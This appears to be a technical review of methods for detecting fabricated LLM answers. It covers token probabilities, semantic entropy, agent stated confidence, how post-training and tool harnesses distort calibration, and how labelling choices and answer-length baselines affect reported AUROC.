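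Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two steps. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.8, both succeed with probability 0.64 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their successes. The difference between independent and perfectly correlated steps grows quickly with the number of steps. Twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed 36% of the time if they are independent and 95% of the time if they always fail together.

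The chance that every step succeeds is always the chance that the first succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time and always fail together, this is 0.8 × 1. But estimating these conditional chances requires runs in which every earlier step succeeded, and those become rare late in a long task. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but agents often retry a search or correct a mistake.

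Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent gets text descriptions and has to do chores within 50 steps. A planning program gives the route to the goal from any position, so they counted a step as a mistake if it made the remaining route longer. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of mistakes at that point, but 62% were. Over all 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the real figure was 27%. The predictions were too low because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

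That calculation used measured success rates, but a monitor has only the agent's confidence, which can be wrong in the other direction. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied together its confidence in each answer. The calibration error rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. Most of the increase came from multiplying confidence scores that were too high, and very little came from dependence between the steps.

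### An agent's stated confidence against a step counter

The operator could instead ask the agent at each step how likely it is to complete the task. Lin and colleagues tested this with confidence that the models stated in words, not with token probabilities. They compared the stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. The baseline is built from past runs, by measuring how often those that reached step 5, for example, ended in success.

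In the first of two tasks, HotpotQA, an agent answered 300 questions by searching for pages, with at most six steps per question. In the second, ALFWorld, the agents had up to 50 steps. The table gives the AUROC for telling runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, pooled over all steps.

| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
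| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence doesn't consistently beat the step counter, a baseline that uses no information about what the agent is doing. On HotpotQA, stated confidence was slightly better, but the difference could be chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, it was clearly better at ranking, but those runs averaged only 2.7 steps and varied little in length, so the step number carried almost no information. In ALFWorld, the step counter did much better with both models.

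The step counter does well in ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing runs continue until they run out of steps. The easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. With Llama, stated confidence was worse than guessing because it tended to be higher in runs that would fail. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of only 0.71, still below the step counter's.

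The agents also became more overconfident as a run went on. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. With Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, it went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama and Gemini were overconfident from the start and became more so. An average over all steps can hide this trend when early underconfidence partly cancels out later overconfidence. Both ALFWorld models' confidence in individual actions was too low throughout, so it would need a separate correction from the stated chance of success.

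Confidence in the action didn't reveal the first mistake either. On average, that mistake came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models' stated confidence in the action was around 0.85. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before. Yet only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs succeeded in the end, so a warning that comes only when the run is visibly in trouble is usually too late. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps the agents used up in recovering.

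These results cover four combinations of model and task, and the long runs come from fairly small models. They also exclude trained methods that use features of the whole run, which may do better. But any agent monitor, including one based on token probabilities, is still worth comparing with a step counter. A score that adds up uncertainty over the steps will rise as the run gets longer, so it can have a good AUROC simply because long runs tend to fail.

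### Token entropy when the model uses tools

Agents depend on a harness, the software that calls the model, runs its tools, passes back the results and manages its memory. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models alone and inside three harnesses, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, they measured token entropy from the most likely tokens at each position, on competition mathematics and two sets of difficult, mostly scientific questions.

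Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the run ended with a right or wrong answer. A simple explanation is that a calculator's output gives the model something definite to copy and discuss, which makes the next words easier to predict. They are just as easy to predict if the model gave the calculator the wrong sum, so a monitor that treats falling entropy as a sign that the agent has found the answer would give the same result in both cases.

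Zhou and colleagues also found long failed runs with low average entropy, both when the model worked alone and when it ran inside OpenCode. Repetition may be part of the reason, since repeated text is very predictable. On one of the question sets, they labelled 37% of the wrong OpenCode attempts and 39% of the wrong ZeroClaw attempts as repetitive. They didn't test whether those were the attempts with low entropy, so this explanation is a guess.

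The harness also changes which questions a model gets wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen alone answered 159 correctly. In each harness, it solved 8 to 13 questions that it had missed alone, but failed on 18 to 36 that it had got right. Runs also differ in length and in how much of their text discusses tool results, and both can shift the average entropy. A threshold that works for a model in one harness may therefore fail in another, so the operator should repeat the measurement after changing the harness.

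Pooling tokens from many runs can make that measurement misleading. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of Gemma's failed work in ZeroClaw was tool use. The pooled figure was 61%, but all the tool use came from one very long run out of 75. Calculating the share for each run and then averaging gave 1.3%. Entropy pooled over tokens has the same weakness, so an operator should compute entropy for each run before comparing successes with failures.

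## Checking what post-training has done to the signal

Most operators deploy post-trained models rather than base models. Post-training can inflate a model's confidence in all its answers, which an operator can correct for. It can also give right and wrong answers the same score, in which case no correction to the scores can separate them.

### The early evidence

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report recorded the higher ECE without analysing how the scores themselves had shifted. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in the one post-trained model they examined. Changing the temperature used to compute its probabilities corrected much of the miscalibration,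 which suggests that post-training had mainly exaggerated the model's confidence.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, looked for the same pattern in 14 chat models. They asked multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. However, the more accurate models' probabilities were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Mixtral 8x7B was one of the exceptions, with 69% accuracy and an AUROC of only 0.62. Plaut and colleagues expected ranking to keep improving as models became more capable, but results for newer models are mixed.

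### Six models and their base versions

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight chat models with their base versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, which labels the user's text and the assistant's text. They ran each chat model with and without the template to separate its effect from that of the training. The table gives the ECE.

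| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.13 and the template added another 0.03. Most of the increase therefore comes from the training, so an operator can't undo it by prompting a chat model as if it were a base model.

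Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42. A model with that accuracy would have the same ECE if it were 100% confident in every answer, so Gemma must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes an ECE over all four options, which would be only 0.21 for such a model, so the published figures seem to cover just the chosen answer.) Llama 3.1 8B was right 69% of the time and probably averaged about 86% confidence, which leaves more room for its confidence to differ between right and wrong answers.

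Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the chat models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either as the assistant's message or as part of the user's. Confidence was higher when it appeared as the assistant's, by 0.16 on average with P(True) and by 0.27 when the model chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high". A monitor that asks a model to check its own answer within the same conversation will therefore tend to get an inflated score.

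Multiple-choice tests may make the loss of calibration look more general than it is. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, after instruction tuning, many uncertainty measures were significantly less calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but some may have improved on open-ended ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more confident without consistently improving their calibration.

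### Why training on text calibrates meanings

A base model's training only scores the next token, so it isn't obvious why the model should be calibrated over the meanings of whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. They measure confidence by sampling. If 35 of 50 answers to a question mean "Paris", the model has a confidence of 70% in Paris. Suppose that on questions where the confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict text better if it lowered the probability of every wording of that answer until they added up to 60%, and raised the probabilities of all other answers in proportion. The average training penalty per question would fall by

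0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.3) = 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated by this measure of confidence if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its penalty. Unlike Kalai and colleagues' result, this one covers every level of confidence and applies to answers grouped by meaning.

The rest of the argument is less certain. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds any improvement the model can easily learn, but existing proofs cover only weaker versions of this assumption. The adjustment is also difficult because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely overall, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, which might be "It's" or "The". It can do this only if it has an internal estimate of how likely it is to answer "Paris".

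A model may well have such an estimate for a simple factual question. It usually won't have one for a long maths problem, because the final answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that step-by-step reasoning can make even a base model poorly calibrated.

### Why rewards concentrate the probability

The theory also covers instruction tuning on example answers, which normally uses the same cross-entropy penalty. But much of post-training rewards whole answers that people prefer or that a program has found to be correct. Suppose that on some type of question, the model's first choice is right 60% of the time, its second 30% and its third 10%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the three choices those probabilities. If each correct answer earns one point, sampling in those proportions earns an average of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while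 always giving the first choice earns 0.60.

Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If the penalty has strength λ, the best strategy is to multiply each original probability by e^(expected reward ÷ λ) and rescale. In the example, the first choice rises from 60% to 68% at λ = 1, but to 97% at λ = 0.1. The damage therefore depends on training settings such as λ, as well as on the use of rewards.

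Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives another reason for the rise in confidence. A model's internal representations of different texts tend to point in similar directions, so when an update rewards a token in one text, part of its effect is to raise that token's probability in others. The rewarded tokens are sampled from the model, so most of them already had high probability, and training raises it further. The paper's proof covers only one component of the update, and the other can respond to context.

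In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that post-training had reduced variety in meaning as well as style. This matters because a more uniform style alone wouldn't harm a monitor. They collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 competition maths problems and merged steps with the same meaning to form trees. At each fork, they could measure how strongly a model preferred one continuation over another, whether the two differed only in wording or in approach. Models trained with rewards for checkable answers had stronger preferences between approaches than models trained on example solutions, and they generated fewer distinct continuations. However, two approaches can lead to the same answer, so this doesn't show that wrong final answers had become more unanimous.

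### Base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models compared

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory in over 650 evaluations, each combining a model, a dataset and a style of answer. The models, which included Qwen, Mistral and Llama, had between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, contained factual questions, and two contained maths problems. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning.

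Nearly all the base models, large and small, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether with a phrase or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B gives a better idea of the cause. One was the base model, another was instruction-tuned on example answers, and the third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since DPO is the only one of the three training steps that doesn't minimise cross-entropy on text. However, the comparison covers only one small model family.

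As predicted, reasoning made the models poorly calibrated on the maths problems, but it made the base models underconfident. Their most common answer to a school maths problem was almost always right, even when it made up a fairly small share of the samples. A monitor that flags disagreement among samples would therefore raise many false alarms on the school problems. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the competition problems, so no single correction would work for both.

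### Inflated scores and identical scores

A high ECE can come from inflated scores or from nearly identical ones. Inflated scores are easy to rescale. For a choice between two options, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 0.98 into 0.875 and one of 0.90 into 0.75. The order stays the same, so the AUROC does too. (With more than two options, a temperature can occasionally swap two questions whose scores are close.)

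Rescaling doesn't help when every answer has the same score. Müller and colleagues found something close to this when they asked models from five developers to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and say it removes any signal that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

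That conclusion may be too strong. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 look the same on a calibration chart, but the second implies a tenfold lower chance of error, and a monitor can still rank them. Müller and colleagues focused on calibration and didn't use AUROC as a criterion. An operator should therefore store log-probabilities at full precision and measure how well they rank correct answers above fabricated ones before abandoning them.

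Reasoning models differed by developer. The final letter's probability collapsed in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, which settled on an option early in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their calibration was close to that of the base models or better. But Qwen3 4B did badly in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU test, where it had to give the letter straight away. An operator should therefore test a model with the reasoning settings it will have in use.

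When all the sampled answers have the same meaning, the loss is complete. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, and no formula can turn that one value into two. The share of questions where this happens is called the single-cluster rate. If it is w among questions the model gets wrong and c among those it gets right, then

highest possible AUROC = 1 − w + (w × c) ÷ 2

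because a tie counts as half. If both rates are 40%, even a perfect ranking of the remaining questions gives an AUROC of only 0.68. If the samples are unanimous on 20% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, the limit is 0.86. A high overall rate is therefore no problem in itself, since a model should be unanimous about facts it knows.

### How often all the samples agree

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a single-cluster rate of 40% on the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. All ten sampled answers to each of those questions fell into one group, so semantic entropy was zero for all of them and its AUROC was necessarily 0.5. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions.

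Liu then used 200 of the questions to compare models at different stages of training. Zephyr is a chat model built on Mistral 7B, and Tulu-3 is one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Final model | Base | After instruction tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not available | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu-3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the evidence for this is weak. Zephyr's percentages correspond to 0, 3 and 8 questions. Its average number of groups per question fell by almost the same amount during instruction tuning (from 9.28 to 8.63) as during DPO (to 8.01). Tulu-3 also went through DPO, then training on checkable rewards, and ended with only one unanimous question. The results are much better evidence that models differ widely, so an operator can't assume that one chat model will behave like another.

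Zephyr also helps separate the two kinds of damage, because it comes from the same family as the DPO model that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be overconfident. If answers lose all their variety on only 4% of questions, most of the damage in that family is probably inflated confidence, which an operator could deal with by choosing a new threshold.

The single-cluster rate also depends heavily on the method used to group the answers. Liu's main method compares pairs of adjacent characters, so it responds to wording as well as meaning. On the 200 questions where this method gave Qwen3-14B a rate of 28.5%, three entailment models gave rates between 6% and 9%. On all 790 questions, grouping by embeddings gave 79% instead of 40%. Part of the gap between Qwen3-14B and its base model may therefore come from more uniform wording.

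Answer length also affects the rate. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut it from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts overlap less even when they give the same answer. In another test on 50 questions, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the rate from 62% to 38%, so extra randomness reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for this purpose. Many of its wrong answers are popular errors that a model could have learned from its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues also say the dataset falls outside the conditions of their theory. Poor results on it are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's probabilities can reveal invented dates or names.

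### Where agreement still tracks accuracy

Müller and colleagues had much better results with sampling. They collected 685,000 responses from instruction-tuned and reasoning models to seven sets of science and maths questions. The models wrote out their reasoning, averaging from 286 tokens per response on the simplest arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science. For each prompt, they drew ten responses and measured confidence as the share that reached the same conclusion. Accuracy rose with agreement across model families and datasets. Stated confidence, P(True) and CCP all did badly. CCP multiplies together a confidence value for each token, so its score for a long response falls towards zero whether or not the response is correct.

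These results are compatible with Liu's. Suppose all ten samples agree on 400 of 1,000 questions, and 95% of those answers are right. Agreement is then a fairly well-calibrated guide to accuracy, yet 20 wrong answers still get the best possible score. Müller and colleagues summarised calibration with a correlation across confidence bands that weighted every non-empty band equally, however few answers it contained. This correlation doesn't show how many wrong answers were unanimous. Their questions also had fixed options or numerical answers, so grouping the answers was easier than it would be for free text.

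P(True) is itself a token probability, so post-training can damage it in the same way. Many of the models that Müller and colleagues tested gave their own answers a P(True) close to 1, with no meaningful relationship to accuracy. P(True) can still work on trivia, as it did in Tong and colleagues' tests. On school maths problems, Liu measured an AUROC of 0.61 for P(True), 0.72 for maximum token entropy and 0.85 for response length. An operator should check that P(True) beats response length before adding the extra pass through the model that it requires.

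### Which repairs help a monitor

Temperature scaling makes confidence scores easier to interpret, but it adds little to a monitor that uses a single score. In the two-option example, a threshold of 0.95 before scaling flags the same answers as one of 0.81 afterwards, so the operator could have moved the threshold instead. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a temperature fitted to one dataset transfers poorly to others. A threshold chosen on one kind of question is likely to transfer poorly too.

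The operator could also score the chat model's answer with its base version, by giving the base model a few worked examples, drawing ten short answers to the user's question and counting how many agree with the chat model's. The calibration results for base models make this attractive. However, Nakkiran and colleagues measured base models' calibration on their own answers, so it is an open question how well their confidence would rank a chat model's answers. The base model is also less accurate in some areas. Qwen3 4B's base version scored 68% on MMLU, compared with 73% for the chat version. Many commercial models have no public base version.

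Presenting the answer as the user's is much easier. With P(True), it lowered the ECE by 0.10 on average in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, with improvements ranging from 0.002 for Qwen3 4B to 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B. But they measured confidence in all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option would tend to improve calibration. They didn't report AUROC, so the change may not help rank correct answers above wrong ones. Models trained on human feedback may also tend to agree with users, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, although this didn't cancel the benefit here.

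Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to distinguish between unanimous answers by using logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion uses only the differences between logits. If there are two possible tokens, logits of 20 and 15 give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do logits of 10 and 5. Semantic Energy keeps the overall level, which the probabilities discard. It samples and groups answers in the same way as semantic entropy, then gives each group the score

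energy = −(sum of the mean token logits of the answers in the group) ÷ (number of samples)

where a lower energy means a more reliable answer.

The tests used Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on one English and one Chinese question set. The method's overall AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. On questions where all the samples agreed, the method scored 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy can only score 0.5.

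But beating a constant score is a weak test, and Ma and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary token probabilities. Liu got 0.60 on unanimous questions from token entropy alone, although with a different model and dataset. In the multiple-choice tests by Plaut and colleagues, the highest logit ranked answers worse than the highest probability did for 10 of the 12 models where they could compute both. There is also a theoretical objection to using logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy penalty, so this penalty gives their overall level no fixed meaning. An operator who has access to logits also has token probabilities, and it makes sense to try the probabilities first.

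Developers can also train models to be better calibrated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a method in which the model writes a confidence q next to its answer and the reward depends on both correctness and calibration. One standard way to reward calibration is to deduct (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average deduction is smallest when q = p. But this trains the model's stated confidence and may not improve the probabilities that a monitor uses. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adds that confidence written as a number tends to take only a few values, and proposes training a separate numerical output instead.

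*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding a model for both accuracy and calibration can also make the two goals compete, because they can push its parameters in opposite directions. The paper's method separates the two objectives. On maths and coding tasks, it improved calibration while matching the accuracy of standard reward training.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes the most relevant approach for a monitor that samples answers. It combines each answer's correctness with its agreement with the other samples before calculating the reward, so training changes how the model spreads its probability over answers. Jin and colleagues also fine-tune the model, using an objective that favours less concentrated probabilities. These methods require the ability to train the model, and rewarding the same score that a monitor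 relies on carries risks, which a later section covers.

### A test to repeat after each model update

Since the damage varies so much between models, an operator should measure it again whenever the model, prompt or reasoning setting changes:

1. Keep a fixed set of several hundred questions from the intended use, with known answers. Include some that the model probably can't answer.
2. Run the new version with its production settings. Save the log-probabilities of each answer, if the provider returns them, and ten further samples per question.
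3. Plot the scores of right and wrong answers separately, using log-probabilities so that values near 100% don't run together.
4. Calculate the single-cluster rate for right and wrong answers separately. Use the same grouping method and length limit as before, and read some of the unanimous answers to check the grouping.
5. Compare each score's AUROC with the previous version's on the same questions.

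If the AUROC is about the same but the scores have shifted, the operator only needs a new threshold. If the sampling score has become less reliable because the model more often gives the same wrong answer in every sample, token probabilities may still work, alone or combined with sampling. If neither score ranks answers better than response length does, the operator needs a different kind of check, such as comparing answers with a reference source.

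Small changes may be due to chance. If the model gets 60 of 300 questions wrong and 20% of those wrong answers are unanimous, the 20% figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. A rise to 25% after an update would be too small to act on without testing more questions.

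## Measuring how well the monitor detects fabrication

An evaluation should start with the model's own answers, produced with the same prompt, documents, temperature and reasoning setting that users will get. The operator then labels each answer as fabricated or sound, computes the monitor's scores, and compares them with a trivial baseline such as answer length. The operator should report results separately for each kind of task, because an average can hide a task on which the monitor does no better than chance. Labelling is the step that most often goes wrong, and it can change the AUROC more than switching to a different score does.

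### Labels from word overlap

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many studies use software to compare each answer with a reference answer. A popular measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of that series by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then combines the two into an F1 score. Studies label an answer "hallucinated" if it scores below a cutoff, often 0.3 or 0.5.

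Suppose the reference answer is "1874" and the model writes "The town's first railway station opened to passengers in 1874". One word in ten matches, so the F1 score is 0.18 and a correct answer gets the label "hallucinated". If the reference is "It opened in 1874" and the model writes "It opened in 1847", three words in four match. The F1 score is 0.75, and an answer with a made-up year gets the label "correct".

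Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to real Google searches. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o mini's, which it assigned after comparing each answer with the reference. Each method caught 96% of the answers that people marked wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both should make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers.

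The choice of labels had a large effect on some detectors. For Mistral on these searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels but only 0.58 with GPT-4o mini's, a loss of about three quarters of its margin over guessing. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. But labels based on word overlap, like ROUGE-L's, don't always give higher scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.83 with GPT-4o mini's.

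### How wrong labels distort the AUROC

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish between labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the monitor's score and mistakes that correlate with it. Unrelated mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method. If a is the share of "fabricated" labels that are wrong and b is the share of "correct" labels that are wrong, then

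measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Labelling errors matter most when fabrications are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are fabricated, and the labelling method identifies all 50 but also mislabels 5% of the 950 correct answers as fabricated. About 48 correct answers then carry the "fabricated" label, nearly half of all the answers that do. A monitor with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.65.

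Labeling mistakes that correlate with the score are worse, because they can make a poor method look better than a good one. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, and the sequence log-probability also makes them look suspect, so the score matches the labels on long answers whether or not they contain anything false. Janiak and colleagues showed this by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims. With ROUGE-L labels, four repetitions raised the AUROC on the Google searches from 0.85 to 0.96.

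### Models as judges

Santilli and colleagues checked seven ways of labelling answers against human judgements of 450 answers. Language models used as judges agreed best with people, and their verdicts depended least on answer length. They still make mistakes, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that they are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, the order in which answers appear, and what the judge knows. It also notes that most evaluations either treat the verdicts as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts.

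A judge is most reliable when its task is narrow. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge only decides whether an answer matches the reference, without assessing the facts itself. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a similar set-up that allows only yes or no verdicts. A manual check of 100 outputs found one disagreement between the judge and a human, over a long paraphrase. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, which may contain the same error it is supposed to catch.

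The judge should also be a different model from any that the monitor uses, since shared mistakes would inflate the AUROC. A monitor trained on labelled answers can also learn the errors of the judge that labelled them, so a different judge should label the test answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses Qwen2.5 32B to label the training answers and Llama 3.1 70B for the test answers.

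People should still check a random sample of the verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it marks correct) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks wrong). A standard correction then gives

accuracy = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

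In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge marks 90.25% as correct, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 1. The formula corrects this to 95%, the true accuracy. But it doesn't show which labels are wrong, so the AUROC stays too low until someone rereads the answers labelled as fabricated. This is manageable when fabrications are rare, because few answers have that label.

### What to do with "I don't know"

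An evaluation also needs a rule for refusals, where the model admits that it doesn't know. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, while the OpenHalDet benchmark leaves them out. A refusal is not a fabrication, and counting it as one gives a monitor credit for detecting something the user can already see.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 conference papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said that researchers should keep hallucination and expressed uncertainty apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

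Kim and colleagues propose asking each question in about ten different wordings. If the model answers correctly under any wording, they class the error as recoverable. If it never does, they class the error as persistent, unless the model admits doubt at least once, which puts the question in a separate category. They call persistent errors "confabulations", although OATML uses that word for answers that change from one draw to the next. They tested seven uncertainty-based detectors using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the wordings included an invitation to say "I don't know", the detectors gave the questions with admitted doubt an average score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for both recoverable and persistent errors. The detectors missed half of the persistent errors.

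Kim and colleagues treat the monitor's high scores on questions where the model admits doubt as a failure, which seems too harsh. A question enters that category if the model admits doubt in response to any wording of it, so the model may still have confidently invented an answer to the original question, and the monitor would have been right to flag it. An operator can avoid this ambiguity by labelling the answer the user saw and reporting refusals separately.

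### Answer length as a rival detector

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a monitor should at least outperform a score based only on answer length. Janiak and colleagues tested three such scores: the length of one answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and how much those ten lengths varied. The table gives AUROCs computed using GPT-4o mini's labels and averaged over three question sets, for models that saw five example answers in the prompt.

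| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length | 0.75 | 0.61 |

For Mistral, counting the words in a single answer worked better than perplexity. Semantic entropy beat all three length scores on average for both models, but its lead over the best one was only about 0.02. The paper's claim that length rivals complex detectors is therefore fair, but its claim that length often outperforms them holds only for some detectors and datasets.

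Santilli and colleagues found instead that length ranked last across four models and four datasets once a language model labelled the answers. The treatment of refusals may explain part of the difference, since "I'm sorry, but I don't have information about that" is much longer than a name or a date. Length is easy to compute, so an operator can test it on the same labelled answers as the monitor.

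### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

OpenHalDet gives the broadest comparison. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, with a smaller test on Llama 3.3 70B. Every detector scored the same answers, and the detectors that need samples all used the same five samples. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer by comparing it with the references. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on seven contrasting tasks. SelfCheckGPT here is the version that uses an entailment model.

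| Task | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
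| MBPP (short programs) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| xLAM (calls to software tools) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

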